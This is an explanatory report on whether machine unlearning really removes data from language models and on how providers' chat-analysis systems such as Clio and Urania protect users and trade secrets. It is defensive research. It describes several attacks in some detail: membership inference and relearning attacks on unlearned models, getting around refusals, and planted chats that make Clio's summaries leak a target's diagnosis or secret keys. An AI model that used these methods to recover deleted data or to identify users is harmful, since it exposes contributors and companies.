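AUC here runs in the opposite direction from earlier sections. It is the chance that a deleted text scores as *less* familiar to the model than a similar text the model never saw. An AUC of 0 means every deleted text still scores as more familiar than the unseen texts, and 0.5 means neither group tends to score as more familiar.

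Suppose the provider tries to unlearn all of Halden's chats. The reference model scores 0.50 and the unlearned model scores 0.20, so the leakage is (0.20 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = −60%. In four out of five comparisons, a Halden chat still looks more like training data than an unseen chat does. The model may never output the recipe, but someone with a copy of Dana's chat has good evidence that she sent it.

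If the provider then pushes the unlearning too far, the AUC might rise to 0.80 and the leakage to +60%. The model now assigns Halden's chats a lower probability than unseen chats in four out of five comparisons. It would not assign such a low probability to an ordinary message about primer unless somebody had trained it to, so this also exposes Dana.

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. The table shows the results on news articles for three versions of NPO, which makes a model less likely to produce a text through updates that shrink as the model forgets it. All scores except leakage measure overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

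| Model | Verbatim text | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of articles to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | +24.4% | 0 |
| NPO with ordinary training on the articles to keep | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing predictions on those articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |

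The second version of NPO almost never repeats a deleted article, yet it answers questions about those articles nearly as well as the original model. The deleted articles are also easy to identify. The reference model's AUC was 0.47, so a leakage of +105.8% means an AUC of about 0.97, and nearly every deleted article is less predictable to the model than an unseen one. A company that published only the verbatim score could present this model as a success, although the model protects neither the facts nor the contributor.

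Lee and colleagues count leakage within 5% of zero as a pass. On the news articles, plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, at 5.2%, but the model it produced scored zero on everything else, including the articles it was supposed to retain. On the Harry Potter novels, no method got closer than 24%.

### Dangerous knowledge has no contributor

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive details. The paper's unlearning method lowered one model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%). Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its harmless knowledge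 of virology and computer security.

This benchmark tests knowledge removal. Experts wrote the questions by working out how someone might build a weapon, so no question belongs to a particular contributor, and the benchmark doesn't need a retrained reference model.

Suppose a virologist asks a developer to delete her paper from a model. Perfect deletion would hardly change the WMDP score, because other papers contain the same facts. Conversely, a model that does no better than chance on WMDP might still assign her paper an unusually high or low probability, which would reveal that the developer had used it. Li and colleagues' method uses a collection of biology papers as examples of what to forget, which could make those papers stand out in a way the WMDP score would not show.

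### Three models, two tests

Suppose the original model learned the recipe from all twenty-one chats. Dana asks the provider to delete hers, and Halden wants the recipe removed. The provider could offer them three models.

| Model | Asking about the primer | Membership test on Dana's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without Dana's chat | Fails. The model learned the recipe from her colleagues. | Passes. This is the reference model for her request. |
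| Trained to refuse | Passes. The model says it can't help. | Fails. Her chat still looks familiar. |
| Over-suppressed | Passes, perhaps even if the user rewords the question. | Fails. Her chat looks abnormally improbable. |

The first model is right for Dana but doesn't help Halden. The other two are better for Halden, at least until someone gets around the refusal, but either could get Dana into trouble.

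Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) produced real models much like these in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared set of tools that combines TOFU, MUSE and WMDP so that researchers can run the same tests on every method. In this comparison, the models had to forget some of TOFU's invented authors. A higher forgetting score means the model shows less knowledge of them, and a higher privacy score means its membership test results are closer to the reference's.

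| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on the other authors | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

The model with by far the best forgetting score has the worst privacy score. It also scores much higher on forgetting than the reference model, which was never trained on the authors but can still predict some of the words in an answer. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and usefulness alone, because the privacy measures require a retrained reference model, which a company with a large commercial model wouldn't have. Other settings might have done better on privacy.

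### What critics found in 2024

Even a test of the right goal can be too weak. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of membership attack on unlearned models. The usual attack applies one rule to all records, while the stronger one makes a separate rule for each record, based on comparison models that either never saw the record or learned and then unlearned it.

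On image classifiers, the usual attack was right less than 55% of the time against the best unlearning methods, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The stronger attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Hayes and colleagues then planted private facts, false answers and random strings in the fine-tuning data of Google's PaLM 2 and tried to unlearn them. The stronger attack stayed above 80% accuracy on everything except the random strings. With one of the unlearning methods, the random strings were hardest to detect after two rounds, then became easier to detect because the model had started to give them extremely low probabilities. By the tenth round, the attack did as well as it had before any unlearning.

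Texts differ in how quickly a model unlearns them, and an average can hide this. Suppose half of Halden's chats still look more familiar to the model than any unseen chat, and the other half now look less familiar than any unseen chat. The AUC would be exactly 0.50 and the measured leakage would be zero, but an attacker who looked for both extremes could identify all of Halden's chats.

The stronger attack requires knowledge of the training procedure, similar data and many extra models, so Halden's management is unlikely to use it to find out what Dana did. But the provider has everything it needs to run the attack on a fine-tuned model, and could do so before promising her anything.

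Thaker and colleagues criticised the questions that benchmarks rely on, using tests that weren't designed to trick the models. In one test, they asked about two TOFU authors at once, one whom the model should have forgotten and one whom it should remember. A model trained to refuse often refused both questions, and a method that sorts questions into "forget" and "retain" sometimes answered both. A user could do this to Halden by accident, by asking in one message how to cure the primer and how to clean a spray gun.

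They also showed that TOFU can be almost solved without any unlearning. Their filter searched each question and answer for the full name of an author to be forgotten and, if it found one, replaced the answer with a refusal. It handled at least 99.7% of the forget questions correctly and left all other answers unchanged, even though the model still contained all the information. A similar filter for "Halden" would not stop a competitor who asked about a fast-curing primer without naming the company.

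WMDP had comparable problems. When Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the unlearned models' accuracy dropped to around chance, although the right answer was still among the options. Another method apparently recognised harmless questions by the word "college", which the testing software put in front of many of them. Without that introduction, the method sorted the questions less accurately than chance.

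Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the facts were really gone. Earlier *relearning* tests had trained an unlearned model on some of the forgotten material to see how fast the knowledge returned. The trouble is that such training can teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by using facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events:

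1. They made a model unlearn all the facts.
2. They retrained it on 628 of them.
3. They tested it on 157 others, which the retraining hadn't covered.

The unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That figure includes lucky guesses, so the share of knowledge recovered was somewhat lower, but most of the knowledge had clearly still been in the weights. If the recipes for Halden's older paints are public and the provider made the model forget them along with the unreleased primer's, a competitor might be able to recover the primer's recipe in a similar way, by training the model on the older ones.

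Facts learned in fine-tuning seemed harder to recover than facts learned in pre-training. TOFU uses fine-tuning to add facts about fictitious authors, so it may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pre-training.

Deeb and Roger think membership inference is the wrong measure for preventing misuse, because it tests whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model contains a fact. Their own test is also wrong for Dana's request, because even a model retrained without her chat would fail it.

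### Testing the tests

The three critiques used models that are small and old by current standards, and newer unlearning methods may do better. Researchers have also begun to check the measures themselves, which is the more lasting result. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on TOFU's facts in various forms and 30 on similar material without them. They checked how well 12 measures distinguished the two groups, and whether a measure's result for an unlearned model still held after two kinds of change to the model.

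The first change was *quantization*, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. People routinely quantize downloaded models to run them on cheaper computers, and it doesn't teach the model anything. The second was retraining on the forgotten facts. If retraining raises a knowledge score by 0.2 in the reference model but by 0.4 in the unlearned model, the result is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. A result of 1 means the unlearned model regains the facts no faster than a model that never knew them.

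| Measure | Telling the two groups apart (AUC) | Holding up after quantization | Holding up after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| A simple membership test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

*Extraction strength*, which is based on how much of an answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly, performed best overall. The membership test worked well on ordinary models but was unreliable on unlearned ones, because compressing a model could bring back signs of text it had apparently forgotten. A provider that releases a compressed version of a model should therefore repeat the test on that version.

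This experiment still doesn't separate content from contributors. Some of the 30 models had learned the facts from rewritten versions, and flagging those models also counted as correct. That is right for Halden, which wants to know about the recipe in any wording. For Dana, the same flag could be a false alarm, because a test that detects her colleagues' messages might suggest that hers was in the training data when it wasn't.

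Other recent papers draw the distinction more clearly. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes two questions that need separate attacks: whether anyone can tell that a record existed, and whether its effect is gone from the model. Leak@k and Goel, Ritter and Gurevych's 2026 audit, both described earlier, check more than one answer.

Testing habits have changed more slowly, and in December 2025 *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* still called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. *K-Bench*, published in September 2026, tests thirteen methods in AI agents. It points out that methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that answers to test questions are enough to show what the model still knows. That assumption is riskier for an agent, which might never be asked about the primer but could still write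 the curing time into a spreadsheet.

### What a claim of unlearning has to state

Benchmark developers can reasonably argue that one benchmark needn't measure everything. Li and colleagues built WMDP to measure dangerous knowledge, which a membership score wouldn't measure. They also warn that testing only on WMDP "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues still found four papers that tested only on WMDP.

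Narrow scores are also easier to interpret than combined ones. Dorna and colleagues rank methods by an average of forgetting, privacy and usefulness. Their retrained reference model scores only 0.58 out of 1 because the average favors models that forget more than the reference does, so a method could in principle outscore the model it is supposed to imitate. They acknowledge that a different formula can change the ranking considerably.

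This defence works only if the people reporting a score explain what it is evidence for. Hayes et al. and Thaker et al. both complain that unlearning papers rarely specify the attacker. The goal, the reference model and any other copies of the content matter just as much. For the primer, a provider would have to make two quite different statements.

| | Claim to Dana | Claim to Halden |
|---|---|---|
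| Goal | The model behaves as if her chat had never been in the training data. | The model can't supply the recipe. |
| Reference model | One retrained without her chat | One trained without any text that contains the recipe |
| Other copies | Twenty chats remain, so the model may still know the recipe. | How the provider searched for other chats, and how many it found and removed |
| Attacker | Someone who has a draft of her chat and can see the model's probabilities | A competitor who asks in many different ways, and perhaps fine-tunes the model |

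For a large commercial model, the provider probably can't afford either reference model. It could run the comparison on a smaller model and say so, or report that it only checked the answers. "We asked 500 questions about the primer, and the model never gave the recipe" is a modest claim, but Halden would understand it. Halden would also know to ask whether customers can fine-tune the model, since the test shows little about what a competitor could recover by fine-tuning.

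## What do monitoring logs reveal once identifiers are gone?

Even if a provider removes Halden's recipe from its model, the twenty-one chats may still be in its *monitoring log*. The log stores prompts, outputs, classifier scores and account data, which the provider uses to detect misuse and study how people use the chatbot. Anyone who can read the log can look up the recipe without attacking the model. Providers therefore limit who sees the raw text, and they usually remove names or release only summaries when they share information from the log.

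### Why safety logs stay linked to accounts

A provider that threw away all account data would struggle to stop misuse that is visible only when many accounts do the same thing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a large group of chats in which users asked Anthropic's Claude for search-engine keywords on one topic. None of these chats broke the rules by itself. Anthropic looked at the accounts behind them, concluded that they were part of a coordinated scheme, and removed the accounts.

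As long as a provider wants to be able to ban someone, it needs the list that matches codes to accounts. It can therefore pseudonymise the log but not make it anonymous, so Dana remains traceable.

Investigators also need to read some chats, and not all of them are harmful. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, questions about network programming and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A chat about additives and oven temperatures could plausibly set off a classifier for dangerous chemistry. A reviewer who opened it would see the recipe and could trace Dana.

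### Retention, opt-outs and zero retention

How long a chat stays in the log depends on the provider and on what has happened to the chat. OpenAI keeps deleted chats for 30 days, Google keeps chats its reviewers have read for up to three years, and Anthropic keeps de-identified data for up to five. OpenAI's security exception makes sense for flagged chats, since users who broke the rules could otherwise delete the evidence.

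A provider may still use chats for other purposes after a user opts out of training. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) advises scientists to look for exceptions for feedback and safety review, and notes that an agreement may cover de-identified analysis, aggregation, retention and review separately. In 2026, for example, Anthropic analysed Claude chats for outside researchers. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the sample from its coding tool included only users who had let the company use their data to improve its models. The appendix mentions no such condition for ordinary Claude chats.

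Some businesses negotiate *zero retention*, where the provider agrees not to store their prompts and answers. Anthropic's rules for Clio, its tool for analysing chats, show that this is stricter than an ordinary business contract (Tamkin et al., 2024).

| Type of account | In published studies? | In safety analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Free or paid personal account | Yes | Yes |
| Access for a company's own software (API) | No | Some of it |
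| Trusted organisation with a zero-retention agreement | No | No |

Zero retention protects both Dana and Halden because it leaves no text for a thief to steal or a reviewer to read. It also means the provider can't investigate later, which is presumably why Anthropic refers to "trusted organizations" here. But a zero-retention agreement, like Halden's other business terms, wouldn't cover an engineer's personal account.

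### How Clio turns chats into summaries

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. It works in six steps:

1. **Extracting features:** A small model reads each chat and answers set questions, such as what the user wants. Anthropic instructs it to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. Dana's chat might become "The user asked how to shorten the curing time of an industrial primer."
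2. **Clustering:** Software converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, then groups chats with similar numbers.
3. **Minimum sizes:** The software drops any cluster with too few chats or too few accounts.
4. **Summarising:** A larger model reads 50 answers from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
5. **Auditing:** Another model rates how easily each description could identify someone, and Clio removes those that fail.
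6. **Sorting:** A model arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to particular kinds of writing.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 chats costs about $49. They tested it on almost 20,000 artificial chats whose topics they knew, and it put 94% under the right heading.

The privacy test used a sample of 5,000 real chats. The auditor rates text from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. A score of 2 means the text could identify a specific organisation or community. About 10% of the raw chats scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the first step. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

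This is good evidence for identity privacy if the auditor is reliable. Tamkin and colleagues found that it correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. They made the privacy-violating examples by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, into harmless descriptions.

The auditor rates whether a text identifies someone, regardless of how sensitive it is. In Anthropic's instructions, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts is an example of a 5 because it could be about anyone, while a request for help with the website of a named bubble-tea shop is a 2. By this standard, "a primer that cures in 40 minutes at 80 °C with 3.2% of the additive" would probably score 4 or 5. The audit therefore can't show that the descriptions were free of trade secrets.

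In practice, Clio hides a lot of content anyway, because a two-sentence summary of a hundred unrelated chats has little room for any one user's curing temperature. The risk to Halden arises when the chats in a cluster are related.

### Twenty accounts and one secret

Tamkin and colleagues don't give Clio's minimum sizes, so suppose that a provider requires at least fifteen accounts per cluster. Dana's chat ends up among questions about production schedules, but her twenty colleagues' chats form a cluster of their own. Twenty is more than fifteen, so the provider publishes this description:

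*Develop a fast-curing metal primer for low oven temperatures. Users adjusted the concentration of an additive and asked why the coating stayed tacky.*

The description names nobody, and nobody could use it to show that a particular engineer had used the chatbot. But a competitor now knows that somebody is working on such a primer and that the additive matters, although the numbers are still secret.

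The minimum fails here because it counts accounts. In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic says its thresholds require each insight to represent "a meaningful diversity of users". Twenty colleagues who share a laboratory are not very diverse, but if they use personal accounts, they appear to be unrelated. Halden's business account would link them, but Anthropic excludes business accounts from its published studies.

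Anthropic's instructions for naming clusters could increase the risk of exposing confidential content. Anthropic asks for specific names over vague ones, and suggests naming a cluster after a particular technology if many clusters concern it. Specific names help investigators recognise abuse, but a competitor would learn more from "fast-curing metal primer" than from "industrial chemistry".

Random sampling may protect Halden better than the minimum does. If the provider analyses 10% of all chats and each of the twenty engineers has had one chat about the primer, the chance that at least fifteen engineers appear in the sample is about one in 100 billion. If each has had 30 such chats, the chance is over 99.9%. Sampling therefore gives little protection to a secret that a team works on every day, though one that came up once is fairly safe.

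Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to outside researchers. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each based on roughly 250,000 chats. The researchers chose the questions but received only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic has also published. Anthropic staff checked every description by hand before sharing it.

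Anthropic also gave the descriptions to a group at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users. The group identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording had survived in the description. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, because the link revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation. It thinks a company's internal tool is very unlikely to be identified this way, since many unrelated users would have to be using it.

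That argument is incomplete, because the users counted toward the minimum may be related. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. A minimum of 100 accounts would protect Halden's team of twenty but might not protect a company with 500 engineers on one project.

Anthropic's list of harms to prevent includes "organizational disclosure", which it calls a commercial confidentiality concern rather than a personal privacy one. Its example is a recognisable company's unannounced product plans. The rule applies only if a reader can tell which company it is. The description of the primer would count as a violation if it mentioned an additive that only Halden buys, but not if the additive were common, even though a competitor could learn just as much about the primer.

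### Urania and the cost of noise

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. The system groups chats by meaning, as Clio does, but adds random noise to the centre and size of each group. A first model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most frequent ones to a second model, which writes the group's description without seeing any chats.

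Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats. The table shows what share of the topics in the Clio-style descriptions also appeared in Urania's. A lower ε means stronger protection. Each total is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total ε per chat | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
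| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The weakest setting with noise produced about 3,700 clusters, and the strictest produced about 300. Liu and colleagues suspect the noise may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which.

A language model that compared individual descriptions rated Urania's better than the Clio-style system's 62% to 70% of the time, but when it graded each description separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Urania can describe a chat about as well as the Clio-style system and still miss most of the topics people discuss.

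In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google applies Urania to real chats in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images. People often upload photographs of themselves and their families for this, so a strong privacy guarantee for each chat is valuable.

The guarantee gives Halden little protection. It covers single chats rather than users or companies, so even at the strictest setting the total ε for twenty chats is 100, which rules out practically nothing. The keyword list helps much more. If the list contains "chemistry" and "manufacturing" but no curing times, the second model never receives Halden's curing time and so can't pass it on.

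How much this helps depends on where the keywords come from. In one version, Liu and colleagues took them from public chats, which wouldn't contain the name of an unannounced project. In another, a model proposed words from the private chats, and software kept those that occurred often enough. A project name used by twenty engineers could in principle get onto that list, but it would also have to remain after the list was cut from several thousand words to about 200.

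OpenAI gets a similar benefit without differential privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use removes identifiers, sorts chats into predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. A predefined category can't reveal a recipe that nobody at OpenAI knew about when they wrote the list. But analysts find only what they thought to look for, whereas Anthropic built Clio to discover uses that nobody had predicted.

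### Attacks on the summaries

The protection from a minimum group size also depends on the other accounts in the group belonging to real, independent people. Annamalai and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker supplies some of the chats. They ran their own copy of Clio on a mix of real public chats and artificial medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wrote chats designed to make the published description reveal the target's diagnosis.

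When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker worked out the diagnosis for 34% of the targets, a modest gain over the 22% from the known facts alone. More worryingly, the attacker could tell which answers to trust. An attacker who answered only when the description gave the diagnosis away answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time. With 100,000 chats in the analysis and five known symptoms, such an attacker answered for 2% of the targets, again without a mistake.

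Across four families of models, the automated auditor caught none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a diagnosis, and it gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its explanations cited the absence of names and locations.

A smaller test, closer to Halden's situation, targeted 100 artificial chats in which a user asked for help building an app and included a secret access key. An attacker who knew the company's name and the type of app recovered 56 of the keys. This was easier because the users in the chats insisted that the key appear exactly as written. A random key doesn't identify its owner, so this was a failure of content confidentiality in a system designed mainly to protect identity.

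Urania made the attacker much less certain. At an ε of 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48% of the time with Claude models, because noise sometimes put unrelated diseases into the descriptions. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at an ε that high, so noise can be useful in practice even when the guarantee is weak. Kairouz also co-wrote the Urania paper, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

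Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Attackers would have to plant chats without knowing a study's timing or questions. The chats would then have to get through random sampling, the minimum sizes and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance, and that Anthropic didn't consider this in its audit.

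Anthropic is probably right that few people would attempt this attack today, and nobody has shown that it works on the live system. But each of Anthropic's obstacles only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and attackers will have more to gain if Anthropic publishes more studies.

### Can chat analysis reveal where a field is heading?

Summaries could also reveal a research direction without any attack. Tom Howarth examined this possibility in a *Science* article of 20 October 2026, which Research POP summarises. Analysing scientists' chats collectively might show which problems are attracting attention, where researchers are stuck, and which lines of work seem close to a breakthrough. That could help a rival even if the analysis contained no names or complete results.

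Howarth also asks whether protections designed for large populations work in small fields, where a few people who keep discussing an unusual problem stand out. He raises this as a possibility and does not claim that it explains the disputes over OpenAI's mathematics or Anthropic's enzyme discovery.

Suppose 40 people in the world work on a certain equation. In April, four of them discuss it with a chatbot. In May, after one group finds a promising method, 25 do. If each monthly summary lists only topics discussed by at least 15 accounts, the equation is missing from April's summary and appears in May's. Anyone who compares the two can see that something has happened in the field.

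Differential privacy would hardly disguise a jump from four scientists to 25. If each scientist counts once and ε is 1, the noise typically changes a count by about one. It hides whether any particular specialist took part, but the higher count still raises the probability that each of them did from 10% to about 63%. Requiring at least 50 accounts per topic would keep this topic out of every summary, along with all other activity in fields this small.

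Providers already study scientists as a group. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a special ChatGPT plan to study, among other things, how they develop research questions. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The main findings of both papers describe how scientists work, such as how often they ask AI to propose ideas, rather than which problems are promising.

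But publication rules don't limit what a provider's own staff can ask. The 1,819 scientists fall into seven fields and three age groups, an average of about 87 people per combination. An analyst with access to the messages could ask about much smaller groups without publishing the answer. A scientist whose rival works at an AI company therefore depends mainly on the company's rules about who may query the log and for what purpose.

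### People who read the chats

Some work still requires people to read the chats themselves. Tamkin and colleagues argue against routine human review because it is repetitive, can expose reviewers to distressing material, and can't keep up with millions of messages a day. But to check the accuracy of Clio's summaries, Anthropic staff had to compare 200 of them with the original conversations, and they judged 96% accurate. In the studies with outside researchers, nobody could read the underlying chats, and Anthropic acknowledges that this made misleading categories hard to catch.

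News reports revealed in September 2026 that contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read filtered ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. OpenAI gives them the conversations for a similar reason, since a summary wouldn't show them whether an answer was correct.

The difference between a summary and a filtered chat matters far more to Halden than to Dana.

| Reader | What they see | Dana's identity | Halden's recipe |
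|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who uses Clio | Descriptions of clusters | Well hidden | Numbers probably hidden, project possibly visible |
| Contractor who rates answers | The chat, after a filter has removed personal information | Hidden unless other details give it away | Fully visible |
| Safety investigator | The chat, with a link to the account | Available | Fully visible |

A provider that wants good ratings has a reason to send technical chats to contractors who understand them. A contractor who knows paint could recognise the value of the recipe in Dana's chat, which others might miss, and only a confidentiality agreement would stop that contractor from using it.

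### Twenty million chats in court

A court can also order a provider to hand over its logs. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, asked for ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified chats. OpenAI had drawn them at random from chats held between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excludes chats from OpenAI's business, education and API customers.

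OpenAI objected mainly that the order covers far too much. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) of 24 November, it wrote that the news organisations concede that more than 99.99% of the chats are unrelated to their copying claims. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant chats out of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the news organisations' work and hand over only those. In a second *Memorandum of Law* (2025), from December, it also objected to giving the logs to the other group of plaintiffs, who are suing as a class.

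The case for the full sample is that unrelated chats can also be evidence. Wang found that they could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. For example, to judge how often people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper, a court also needs to see what else they use it for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Wang also considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its evidence. A search that OpenAI designed might also miss articles that ChatGPT had reproduced without naming the newspaper.

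Wang relied on three privacy safeguards, each protecting something different: the smaller sample, de-identification, and a protective order that restricts how the parties may use the evidence (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026).

The smaller sample helps Dana and Halden equally. OpenAI stores tens of billions of chats. If the total is 20 billion, and all twenty-one Halden chats come from personal accounts and the period the sample covers, there is about a 2% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.

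De-identification helps Dana, subject to the weaknesses described earlier, but it leaves the recipe in the text. If a Halden chat ended up in the sample, only the protective order would keep the recipe confidential. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* mentions "attorneys' eyes only" terms, which normally keep material from the opposing side's employees. A newspaper's lawyers would also have little use for a primer recipe. The order protects the recipe reasonably well as long as everyone obeys it and nobody breaks into the law firms' computers.

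OpenAI's search would have protected Halden better, because a chat about primer would never have left the company. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused in December to reconsider. She held that OpenAI had not shown how de-identified chats under a protective order put users' privacy at risk. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

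The arguments in court were about the privacy of ChatGPT's users. If an employee had typed a company's secret into a personal account, the company would have had its own reasons to object, but it would probably never have learned that the secret was in the sample. OpenAI had no way of knowing which chats contained company secrets, and de-identification removes the company names that might have helped it check.

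## What does trade-secret law protect that privacy law does not?

Privacy law protects people, so Halden, a company, couldn't use it to protect its recipe. It would rely on trade-secret law instead. A *trade secret* is information that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because it is not generally known.

The main US trade-secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), whose text is in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Its EU counterpart is *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. The US has no general federal privacy law, so the table compares both with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

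| | DTSA | Trade Secrets Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Business, technical or scientific information in any form | Information unknown to people who normally deal with that kind of information | Information relating to an identifiable person |
| Does it have to be secret? | Yes | Yes | No. A published phone number is still personal data. |
| Does its value have to come from secrecy? | Yes | Yes | No |
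| Does the holder have to guard it first? | Yes, with reasonable measures | Yes, with reasonable steps | No |
| Who can sue? | The owner | Whoever lawfully controls the secret | The person the data is about |

Halden's three numbers are ordinary by themselves, since many coatings cure in 40 minutes or at 80 °C. The Directive covers this case because information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". US courts can also protect combinations. According to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), a California court held in September 2026 that a security company's system for compiling and analysing data, some of it public, could plausibly be a trade secret.

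If a provider removes "Dana Ruiz, Halden Coatings" from the chat, the remaining text may no longer be personal data. But the recipe in it is still valuable and unknown to competitors, so it is as much a trade secret as before.

### When is a chat or a model anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under recital 26 in its explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, has a means of identifying them that it is reasonably likely to use. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* lists the factors for judging that likelihood, including cost, time and available technology.

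Text can therefore become personal data in law as it gets easier to identify who wrote it. AI agents like those of Lermen and colleagues can now identify some forum users for a few dollars each, so text that was anonymous a few years ago may be personal data today.

The answer can also differ between two organisations that hold the same text. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the dispute began with the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the writers that it would. The Court decided three points:

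- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so a regulator doesn't have to analyse its content or effects to establish that.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. It may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the writers.
- The agency still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

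The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way.

Suppose a provider sends Dana's chat to a contractor under the label "User 4471" and keeps the list that links labels to names. The chat is personal data for the provider but perhaps not for the contractor, even though both can read the recipe in it.

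The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied the test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it by asking the model questions, is insignificant. The Board tells regulators to consider how well a model resists attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. A model could pass this test and still reveal Halden's three numbers to a competitor, because a curing schedule with no link to a person isn't personal data.

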